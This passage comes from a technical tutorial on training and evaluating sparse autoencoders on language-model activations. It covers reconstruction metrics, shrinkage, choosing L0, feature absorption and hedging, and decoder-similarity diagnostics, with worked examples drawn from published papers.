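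where $S(z)$ is the sparsity penalty and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is any auxiliary term, such as the AuxK loss. Each term needs its own curve.

### What each curve should do

The reconstruction error should fall steeply at first and then slowly. Wider dictionaries take longer to converge. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed grew with roughly the 0.6th power of the width on GPT-2 Small and the 0.65th power on GPT-4, so a dictionary ten times as wide needs about four times as many tokens.

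The error should level off well above zero. Gao and colleagues' fitted formula for GPT-4 has a floor that depends on $k$ but not on the width. The floor is about 20% of the error from always predicting the mean activation when $k$ = 32, and about 18% when $k$ = 128. The dictionary can also keep changing after the loss curve flattens. In one experiment in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, the reconstruction loss flattened by epoch 20, but the decoder directions from separate runs kept growing more alike for over 1,000 epochs.

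If the error stalls early and high, the first thing to check is the dead count, and the second is whether $\lambda$ is too large. The learning rate may also be wrong for the width. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training converged was proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ latents, so a dictionary four times as wide needs about half the rate. Above that limit, the loss tends to spike or diverge. On GPT-4 they had to clip large gradients to prevent this. Their AuxK term also very occasionally became NaN at large scale, and they set it to zero at those steps to avoid destroying the run.

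Resampling also causes spikes in the loss. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth after each resampling and raised it again over 1,000 steps. They also found it important to shuffle activations from long texts before training. Without shuffling, a batch contains many tokens from the same few documents, and the loss is likely to vary with their subject matter.

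The sparsity term rises during a warm-up because $\lambda$ is rising, and the reconstruction error may rise with it. Plotting $S(z)$ without the coefficient shows how the latents are changing. Total losses from runs with different values of $\lambda$ are not comparable.

The AuxK term is easiest to read when divided by the main reconstruction error. In the earlier example, the main error was 1 and the auxiliary error was 0.49, so a dead latent accounted for about half of the main error. A ratio near 1 means the dead latents explain almost none of the error and are unlikely to revive soon.

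### Two ways the L1 penalty misleads

In the earlier example, shrinkage turned a true value of 2 into 1.95. For any single active latent with a decoder direction of length 1 and a true value of $a$, the loss $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest at

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

The shortfall is the same for every value of $a$, so weak firings lose the largest fraction of their value. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a true value of 0.1 shrinks by half, and a value below 0.05 becomes zero.

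The formula applies when the code sums the squared error over the activation's dimensions. If the code averages over $d$ dimensions instead, the shortfall is $d\lambda/2$, so the same $\lambda$ shrinks latents 768 times as much in a 768-dimensional model. This matters when copying a value of $\lambda$ from another codebase.

The effect of the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the activations. The blog post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the reconstruction error grows with the square of the activations' length, while the penalty grows linearly with the length. If one layer's activations are ten times as long as another's, the same $\lambda$ has a tenth of the effect on the layer with the longer activations. Rescaling every layer's activations to a mean squared length of 1, as O'Neill and colleagues do, removes this discrepancy.

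Correcting the latents' values repairs only part of the damage from an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the choice of active latents in trained SAEs, then searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. The values rose on average in the L1 SAEs, as expected from shrinkage, but had no such bias in the TopK SAEs. Even after the correction, the L1 SAEs remained worse than the TopK ones.

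Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar result with Gated SAEs, in which one part of the encoder determines which latents fire and another estimates their values. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part. When they added a separate estimate of the values to a frozen L1 SAE, the shrinkage went away, but the Gated SAE kept most of its advantage, so the L1 penalty apparently leads to worse directions too.

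The other problem is the scaling loophole, in which training shrinks the latent values and lengthens the decoder directions to compensate. Brzozowski and Chung point out in *Aligned Training* (2026) that this can make the L1 penalty arbitrarily small. When it happens, the L1 curve keeps falling and the decoder directions keep getting longer, while L0 and the reconstruction error stay flat.

Code that holds the decoder directions at length 1 rescales them after every step. Gao and colleagues also remove the part of the gradient that points along the decoder direction, because it interacts badly with Adam when the rescaling then undoes the change in length. Alternatively, the penalty can include the decoder lengths:

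$$S(z) = \sum_i z_i\,\|d_i\|_2$$

Doubling $d_i$ and halving $z_i$ leaves this sum unchanged, so rescaling doesn't lower the penalty. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but Gao and colleagues still normalise their decoders because it slightly improves the reconstruction.

### Mean squared error and explained variance

Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared reconstruction error averaged over tokens. Some code also averages over the $d$ activation dimensions, which makes the result $d$ times smaller. MSE depends on the scale of the activations, so a raw value is useful only for following one run or comparing runs on the same activations.

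Gao and colleagues divide the MSE by the error from always predicting the mean. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, and one minus it is the explained variance in the form Brzozowski and Chung use:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \|x_n - \hat{x}_n\|^2}{\sum_n \|x_n - \mu\|^2}$$

O'Neill and colleagues define it differently:

$$\text{EV}' = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

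where Var is the sum of the variances of all the entries. The second form ignores any error that is the same on every token. Suppose the activations have a variance of 10, the errors have a variance of 2, and the average error is a vector of squared length 1. The first form gives 70% and the second 80%. A large gap between them points to a bad decoder bias.

A different denominator can distort the score much more. Rajamanoharan and colleagues divided the reconstruction loss in some of their runs by the mean squared length of the activations, without subtracting the mean. This is a reasonable way to make training settings transfer between models, but it would be a poor basis for a score. In a layer with an outlier severity of 15, an SAE that returned the mean activation for every token would score 225/226, or 99.6%.

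To measure shrinkage directly, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the relative reconstruction bias:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

$\rho$ is the number by which to divide all reconstructions to minimise the squared error. It is 1 for an unbiased SAE, and shrinkage pushes it lower. For example, a latent that settles at 1.95 instead of 2 gives a $\rho$ of 0.975. In experiments, $\rho$ was close to 1 for Gated SAEs. It was below 1 for L1 SAEs and fell further as the L1 coefficient $\lambda$ rose.

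A simpler check is the ratio of the reconstruction's length to the activation's, which *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* logs. For an imperfect SAE, this ratio should be somewhat below 1. If the SAE leaves 20% of the mean squared length unexplained and has no bias, its reconstructions should be about 11% shorter than the activations. With the same error, a ratio of 1 would mean that the reconstructions were about 11% longer than the length that would minimize the error.

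### When one direction dominates the score

Explained variance weights each direction by its share of the total variance. In many language models, one direction has nearly all of the variance because of massive activations, which are enormous values in a few entries on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Subtracting the mean does not remove them, because they are absent from most tokens.

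Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in the middle layers of ten language models. The first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If $w$ is its share and $U$ is a fraction of variance unexplained, then

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{first}} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero and

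$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1 - w}$$

Suppose the dominant direction accounts for a fraction $w$ of the total variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly. An explained variance of 99% then leaves 3% of the remaining variance unexplained if $w$ is 0.7, 10% if it is 0.9 and 33% if it is 0.97. If $w$ is 0.99, the SAE could reach the same score by learning only the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

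How much a published score is distorted depends on preprocessing. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs rescale every token's activation to the same length. For one of these dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained fraction outside the first component was 1.03 times the overall unexplained fraction on rescaled activations, and 10.9 times on the original activations. The median ratio was 2.1 across Google's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. For Qwen Scope it was 98.8, but removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths lowered it to about 1.03 at the layers tested.

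Computing $w$ on a sample of activations takes minutes. If $w$ is high, leaving out the first token of each text may lower it. This reduced $w$ from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7%. Reporting explained variance with the first component projected out is more reliable.

Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations without that component and added it back to the output. At the same $k$, the error in the other directions fell by 34% on Qwen and by 1–5% on the other models. Whitening had a similar benefit on Qwen, but it raised the total error to 2.4 times that of a standard SAE.

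Averages can also hide failures on particular tokens. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares a standard SAE with variants whose encoders respond to an activation's direction but not its length. Overall explained variance was the same, but the standard SAE failed on the tokens with the longest activations, and most of its latents responded mainly to length. Computing explained variance separately for different activation lengths, for example by quartile, would reveal this failure. It would not show whether the latents match true features, and on artificial data an SAE can have high explained variance and still miss them.

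### Putting the reconstruction back into the network

Squared error treats all directions alike, although the network may depend heavily on some and ignore others. A more relevant test is to splice the SAE into the network, so that later layers receive $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$, and measure the damage to the predictions. The usual measure is cross-entropy (CE), the average negative log probability that the network gives to the actual next token. Loss recovered compares the damage with that from deleting the activation:

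$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose a network has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.2 with the SAE spliced in and to 12.0 with the activation set to zero. The SAE has recovered $1 - 0.2/9$, or 98%, of the loss. If the baseline is instead the mean activation, and this gives a loss of 7.0, the same SAE has recovered only $1 - 0.2/4$, or 95%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider the mean a better-justified baseline. With it, an SAE with hardly any active latents would score near zero, as it should, because its output is close to the mean.

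Neither baseline makes scores comparable between parts of a network. The residual stream is the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs, so setting it to zero erases nearly everything the network has computed, while deleting one layer's contribution may barely change the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues publish the zero-ablated losses for Gemma-7B, whose original loss is 2.54. The last column below gives the score at each place in layer 20 for a hypothetical SAE that raises the loss by 0.02 there.

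| Activation replaced | Zero-ablated loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.59 | 99.9% |
| MLP output | 2.69 | 86% |
| Attention output | 2.57 | 33% |

Cross-entropy increases by the same amount in all three rows, so it is better to report the raw increase alongside the original loss. The increase and the reconstruction scores both depend on L0, so comparisons between SAEs usually plot reconstruction against sparsity.

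Loss recovered can exceed 100%, as it did at the attention output of layer 27 in Gemma-7B. The test text differed from Gemma's training data, and replacing this activation with its mean improved the predictions.

Cross-entropy also misses changes to the probabilities of tokens that did not come next. Suppose the original network gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced network gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the actual next one, the cross-entropy has not changed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

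$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

$P$ is the original network's distribution and $Q$ is the spliced network's. The divergence in the example is 0.42. It is never negative, so improvements on some tokens cannot cancel damage on others, as they can with cross-entropy.

In *ScopeSAE* (2026), splicing in the SAE lowered the cross-entropy, but the KL divergence was more than four times that of a TopK SAE, and the normalised MSE was 0.24 compared with 0.13. The paper attributes this to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that do not help to predict the next token. Even if that is right, the lower loss does not help someone who wants to understand the original network, because the spliced network behaves less like it.

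An SAE can preserve the network's predictions well and still reconstruct its activations inaccurately. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares end-to-end SAEs, which are trained directly on the network's output, with ordinary SAEs that cause a similar rise in cross-entropy. The end-to-end SAEs used far fewer active latents but reproduced the direction of the activations much less accurately. A short fine-tuning phase on KL divergence, studied in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), is a compromise between minimizing MSE and preserving the network's output.

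### What a 98% score cost GPT-4

A raw increase in loss is hard to judge because small differences in loss can separate very different language models. Gao and colleagues therefore convert the increase into pretraining compute, by estimating how much compute it would take to train a language model as good as the spliced one.

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* reports that replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, which uses zero-ablation as the baseline.

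The hypothetical network above shows how both can be true. Suppose that loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. The SAE with 98% loss recovered raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, a factor of 1.067, which gives the network the same loss as one trained with about 28% of the compute.

This measure requires a scaling law for the network's model family, which outside researchers often lack. The comparison is also rough, because a network with a faulty layer may lack different abilities from one that had less training. Still, the measure gives a much better sense of what is missing than a percentage of the damage from deleting everything.

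### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors in GPT-2 Small were surprisingly harmful. He replaced each activation with its reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. SAEs seemed to be systematically losing something that the network used.

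In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed Gurnee's result but questioned the comparison with random errors. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Most of a random error may therefore lie in directions that hardly affect the network's output.

For a fairer baseline, the follow-up work took the difference between two unrelated activations and moved the original activation in that direction by the same distance as the SAE error. It used pairs of real activations as well as artificial ones with the same mean and covariance. This generally did about as much damage as the SAE. The damage was nearly the same at layer 6, but other layers varied considerably. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) summarises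 the follow-up work as showing that the effect disappears, which is a slightly stronger claim than these results support.

The better baseline compares an SAE's error with moving an activation towards an unrelated one. That move also does real damage, which makes the SAE's errors less mysterious, though they are just as harmful. Two errors of equal size can have very different effects, so MSE cannot replace the splicing test when judging a run.

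To study what the errors contain, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the error vector from the original activation, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They interpret the predictable part as including features the SAE has not learned yet. The unpredictable part, which they call nonlinear error, seems to contain fewer of these features. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable latents than new SAEs trained on the predictable part.

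Both parts of the error raised the network's cross-entropy in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless noise. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, widening the dictionary shrank the linear part but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. Running the same regression on a new SAE therefore gives a rough estimate of how much a wider dictionary could help. Training on a narrower range of text may also reduce the linear part. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical text, and these had less linear error than Google's general-purpose SAEs and explained 15–20% more variance.

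### How a wider dictionary can lower the loss and still miss features

A wider dictionary may reconstruct better because it has found more features or because it covers the same features more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) describe the second possibility in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Some features may be curves or surfaces instead of single directions. The days of the week, for example, could form a circle. An SAE can tile such a feature with more and more latents, each covering a smaller part of it, and the loss keeps falling. The 360-latent dictionary described earlier is an extreme case.

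Their model treats training as a decision about how many latents to give each feature. If feature $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and gets $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

For an ordinary feature with a single direction, the first latent reduces $L_i$ from 1 to $\lambda$, and additional latents don't reduce it further. For a curved feature, the assumption is that $L_i$ falls gradually, as $n_i^{-\beta}$.

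Suppose a curved feature occurs on 10% of tokens and already has 1,000 latents, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Another latent for it reduces the loss by about $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 1000^{-1.2} \approx 5 \times 10^{-6}$. Now suppose an ordinary feature occurs on one token in a million and has no latent yet. With $\lambda = 0.1$, its first latent would reduce the loss by only $0.9 \times 10^{-6}$. Adding a latent for the curved feature reduces the loss more until that feature has about 4,200 latents.

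Whether this gets worse with scale depends on how quickly features become rare. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, a growing share of new latents goes to tiling. In one simulation with a single curved feature and $\alpha = 0.5$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The loss would still fall smoothly with width, so we can't tell from the loss curve alone whether new latents are tiling features already found or discovering new ones.

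Nobody knows whether real SAEs are in this situation, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown for real networks. One of the paper's experiments is reassuring. L1 SAEs tiled a circle when the points lay exactly on it, but not when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be weakly or strongly present. In that second case, the loss levelled off after a few latents.

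Measuring the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour is a direct check for tiling, where many latents cover one low-dimensional feature. If thousands of latents tiled one feature, their nearest-neighbour similarities would be close to 1. If the number of such latents grows as the dictionary widens, at least part of the fall in loss comes from tiling.

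## Reading L0 and choosing the sparsity level

Reconstruction scores almost always improve when more latents may fire, so they do not show how many should. Until recently, researchers treated L0 as a free choice. A lower L0 leaves fewer latents to examine for each token but makes the description less accurate. Without known features to check against, neither low nor high values looked wrong, so researchers trained each kind of SAE at several values of L0 and plotted the trade-off.

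Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, equal to the average number of features actually present per token. At the wrong L0, an SAE learns directions that mix several features. If L0 is too low, these mixed directions give a lower reconstruction error than the correct ones would, so the usual dashboard doesn't reveal the problem.

### Artificial data with a known L0

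The paper's main tests use artificial activations, so the experimenters know how many features are active. The smaller test has five perpendicular features, with two active on average, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 1.8. The L0 can be fractional because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents.

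The latents for the other four features each included some of feature 0. With a correlation of −0.4 they included a negative amount of it, and with no correlation they included none. The mixing grew as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

The larger test has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the features. The most common feature occurs in about a third of the samples and the rarest in 5%. On average, 11 features are active per sample.

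| L0 during training | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and the latents for common features are the worst |
| 11 | All 50 true features |
| 18 | Many correct latents, alongside others that mix features |

To find out why the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 learned the wrong directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took the correct SAE and allowed it only 5 active latents per sample. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE with the wrong directions.

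The correct dictionary reconstructs poorly here because about 6 of the 11 features are missing from each reconstruction, and a missing feature of strength 1 adds 1 to the squared error. A latent that mixes correlated features recovers a little of what is missing, so mixing lowers the error even when L0 is only slightly too low. The blog post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes an earlier experiment with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. An SAE trained at an L0 of 4 had an error of 0.42, compared with 0.53 for the correct SAE cut to 4 active latents.

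### Why training moves away from the correct dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so some small change to it would reduce the error.

Suppose a token contains features $i$ and $j$, and latent $i$ fires but latent $j$ does not make the top $k$. Turning latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$ changes its direction to $f_i + \varepsilon f_j$, rescaled to length 1. If both features have strength 1, the squared errors change as follows.

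| Kind of token | Error | At $\varepsilon = 0$ | At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features present, only latent $i$ fires | $(1-\varepsilon)^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 | 0.80 |
| Feature $i$ present, feature $j$ absent | $\varepsilon^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ | 0 | 0.01 |
| Both features present, both latents fire | $2\varepsilon^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ | 0 | 0.02 |

For small $\varepsilon$, the error in the top row falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the error in the other rows rises in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough turn therefore lowers the average error, however rare the tokens in the top row are. Such tokens exist whenever some inputs have more than $k$ active features, so training would then move away from the correct dictionary even if it started there.

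The proof covers a simplified SAE with no biases and the same directions in its encoder and decoder. It predicts mixing whenever features occur together, but in the five-feature experiment mixing appeared only when features were correlated. The decoder bias probably explains the difference, because it can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every token. Mixing the missing feature into a latent can then reduce the error further only if that feature is more or less common than usual when the latent fires. This would also explain the negative mixing, which the proof does not predict.

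An experiment by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) in *Feature Hedging* supports this explanation. They trained an SAE with a single latent on data containing two independent features. The latent learned one feature cleanly, and the bias learned the other at a strength of 0.2, exactly the fraction of samples that contained it.

### Why a low start is harder to repair than a high one

When L0 is too high, many different dictionaries, including the correct one, can reconstruct the data almost perfectly. Training therefore doesn't push the SAE away from the correct dictionary, but it may settle on one that mixes features.

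If L0 changes during a run, starting too low can be worse than starting too high. On the data with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2. They moved both to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then trained for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, while the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the low L0 had trapped it in a local minimum.

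A schedule that changes L0 should therefore approach the target from above. The usual warm-up for L1 SAEs already does this, because it raises the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ from zero. If L0 dropped far below its target early in training and then recovered, the latents may not have recovered too, even if the final L0 is on target.

The blog post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* tries training an SAE on the sum of two reconstruction errors, one computed with a low L0 and one with a high L0. With enough weight on one of the terms, the SAE recovered all 20 features in an artificial dataset, even though neither term used the correct L0. The post tests this method only on artificial data.

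### Plots of reconstruction against sparsity

Researchers usually compare types of SAE by plotting explained variance or loss recovered against L0. A type that reconstructs better at every L0 looks like the better method. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for example, introduced Gated SAEs as a "Pareto improvement", meaning that they do better on one axis without doing worse on the other.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew this plot for their artificial data and added a curve for an SAE built from the true features. Below the true L0, the trained SAEs explained more variance than this correct SAE. At the lowest settings they explained more than twice as much, although their latents bore little resemblance to the true features. Anyone who compared SAEs by variance explained below the true L0 would therefore have rejected the correct one.

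A higher curve at low L0 can thus mean better training or more mixing. The problem may also affect rankings on real models. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) compared Matryoshka SAEs with other types on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40. The Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations slightly less well, so they rank lower on the plot. However, their decoder directions overlapped less, their general latents had fewer gaps, and their latents worked better for detecting or erasing particular concepts.

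The plot is still useful for finding failed runs. An SAE that reconstructs much worse than others of the same type, width and L0 probably has a training problem. Small advantages of one method over another need evidence besides the plot, especially where L0 may be too low.

### Feature absorption, worked by hand

When one feature occurs only alongside another, an SAE can lower its error by mixing the two in one latent. The proof in *Sparse but Wrong* includes an example in which only one latent can fire per token. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with feature 2 on another 40%, and feature 2 never occurs alone. The average error is 0.4 with the correct directions and 0.154 with latent 1 turned partway towards feature 2.

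The example keeps latent 2 fixed on feature 2. If latent 2 can also move, its best direction is midway between the two features. Latent 1 then reconstructs the tokens where only feature 1 is active, latent 2 reconstructs the tokens where both are active, and the error is zero.

In this example, feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, just as a dog is always an animal. *A is for Absorption* calls the result feature absorption, where the latent for the specific feature takes over part of the general feature, and the general latent stops firing when the specific feature is present. An L1 penalty encourages this even without a limit on the number of active latents.

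Suppose the "animal" feature has direction (1, 0) and the "dog" feature has direction (0, 1). A token about a dog has both features at strength 1, so its activation is (1, 1). A token about any other animal has activation (1, 0).

| | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the "animal" latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Decoder direction of the "dog" latent | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
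| Latent values on a dog token | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Active latents on a dog token | 2 | 1 |
| L1 cost of a dog token | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The encoder can easily produce these values. If the "animal" latent's encoder direction is (1, −1), its dot product is 0 with a dog token and 1 with any other animal token.

The change can also happen gradually. If the "dog" latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the "animal" direction, the L1 cost of a dog token is

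$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

The L1 norm of the activations falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, so gradient descent can keep lowering the loss until absorption is complete. L0 drops only at $\delta = 1$, because the "animal" latent still fires weakly before then.

Absorption improves the standard training metrics. In *A is for Absorption*'s artificial data, the general feature occurs in 25% of samples and the specific one in 5%. Full absorption lowers the two latents' combined contribution to L0 from 0.30 to 0.25 and their L1 penalty from 0.30 to 0.27, with no increase in error. But the general latent then fails to fire on a fifth of the samples where it should, and no standard training statistic measures those misses.

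TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty to reduce, but absorption still lowers their reconstruction error. When a dog token needs one latent instead of two, the top $k$ has room for another feature.

In real networks, the general latent may still fire weakly. When the general feature's strength varied in the artificial data, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on samples with both features, and it did not fire when the feature was weaker. Absorption also doesn't require a strict hierarchy. In a test where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present.

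One case from Gemma-2-2B shows how hard absorption is to notice. A published SAE with an L0 of 59 has a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short", where a separate latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction contains only a little of the "starts with S" direction, but the latent fires about five times as strongly as the main one normally does, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the word's first letter. When the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the latent before removing it, this effect largely disappeared.

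Absorption is more likely in a wider dictionary. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent that fired on female words, including the name "Lily", in an SAE with 300 latents. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on it. *A is for Absorption* found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Raising L0 can therefore reduce absorption, but absorption can still occur at the correct L0. The earlier tests with 20 features varied the features' strengths partly to keep absorption out of the results.

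### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary reduces absorption but causes what Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. When two correlated features have to share one latent, the latent learns a mixture of them.

This version of the animal example has a single latent. In one of the paper's cases, the general feature ("animal") occurs alone on 30% of tokens and with the specific feature ("dog") on another 10%. If the latent points exactly along "animal", it reconstructs the tokens about other animals perfectly but leaves an error of 1 on each dog token, so the average error is 0.10. If the latent's encoder and decoder vectors are the same, the best direction leans about 17° towards "dog". This adds small errors on the other animals but reduces the error on dog tokens by more, and the average error falls to 0.07.

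When the features were anti-correlated, the SAE's single latent learned a negative amount of the second feature. Adding a second latent solved the problem for features that were merely correlated, but for features in a hierarchy it replaced hedging with absorption.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure towards fewer active latents | Pressure towards lower reconstruction error |
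| Features involved | One implies the other, or nearly so | Any correlated or anti-correlated pair |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |
| Trace in the general latent | The encoder changes but the decoder does not | Encoder and decoder change together |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the mixing at low L0 as a form of hedging. The SAE has enough latents in total, but a low L0 allows too few of them to fire at once.

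To measure hedging in a real SAE, Chanin and colleagues add 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continue training both the enlarged SAE and an unchanged copy. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move along the new latent's decoder direction. They subtract the movement along random directions to account for noise. On Gemma-2-2b, hedging was by far the worst in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but even SAEs with 65,536 latents showed some. A very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, though much less than a narrow dictionary did.

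One case study added a single latent, which came to fire on style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most in response tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files. This fits the theory, but the test takes too much compute for routine use. After the original training on 250 million tokens, the extended SAE and the unchanged copy each had to be trained on another 250 million.

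The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation with few latents. This prevents gaps in the general latents but makes the inner levels hedge, as narrow SAEs do. Chanin and colleagues weighted the levels differently to balance the two effects. On artificial data, giving the inner level a quarter of the weight produced nearly correct latents. This worked less well when some specific features were much more common than others, because each of these features then needed a different weight.

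On Gemma-2-2b, giving each level three quarters of the weight of the next wider level improved several benchmark scores over both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but it did not eliminate either problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not ensure that SAEs trained at different sparsity levels learn the same latents.

### Two warning signs in the decoder

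Mixing leaves a trace that researchers can measure without knowing the true features. If many latents contain some of the same common feature, their decoder directions overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compute the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

If two unit vectors contain the same third direction with weight $\gamma$ and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine similarity is $\gamma^2$. Random directions in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304-dimensional activation space have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. If every latent contained a shared feature with a weight of 0.3, $c_{\text{dec}}$ would be about 0.09, more than five times the random average. With a weight of 0.1, it would be about 0.0185, only about a tenth above that average.

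$c_{\text{dec}}$ is high when a large fraction of the dictionary shares a component, whereas the nearest-neighbour similarity described earlier detects near-duplicates. A dictionary can easily have one problem without the other.

The use of pairwise similarity goes back at least to *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024). Till argued that sparsity penalties favor latents for common combinations of features, such as the word "the" in mathematical prose, and proposed adding the sum of the latents' pairwise similarities to the loss. When a reader tried a related penalty on a one-layer model, the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at a similar L0. But true features may overlap, and a strong penalty would then push the latents away from them. Using the similarity only to compare runs avoids that risk.

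The other warning sign is a wide histogram of projections, computed for every token and every latent, including latents that did not fire. Each projection is the dot product of the latent's decoder direction with the token's activation after subtracting the decoder bias. Most features are absent from any given token, so in a clean dictionary most projections should be close to zero. If the "dog" latent's direction contains some of the "animal" direction, every token about cats has a clearly positive projection on it, which widens the histogram.

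To compare histograms from different runs, keep all decoder directions at length 1 and use the same activations. The first version of the paper condensed the histogram to a single number:

1. Compute the projections for a batch of $b$ tokens and all $h$ latents.
2. Sort all $b \times h$ of them from largest to smallest.
3. Read off the value at position $n \times b$, where $n$ is well above any plausible L0 but no more than about $h/2$.

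If the dictionary is clean, this value belongs to a latent whose feature is absent, so it should be small. On the artificial data with 50 features, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both plotted values of $n$. $c_{\text{dec}}$ was also lowest near the true L0, even when the 50 features had to overlap in a 40-dimensional space.

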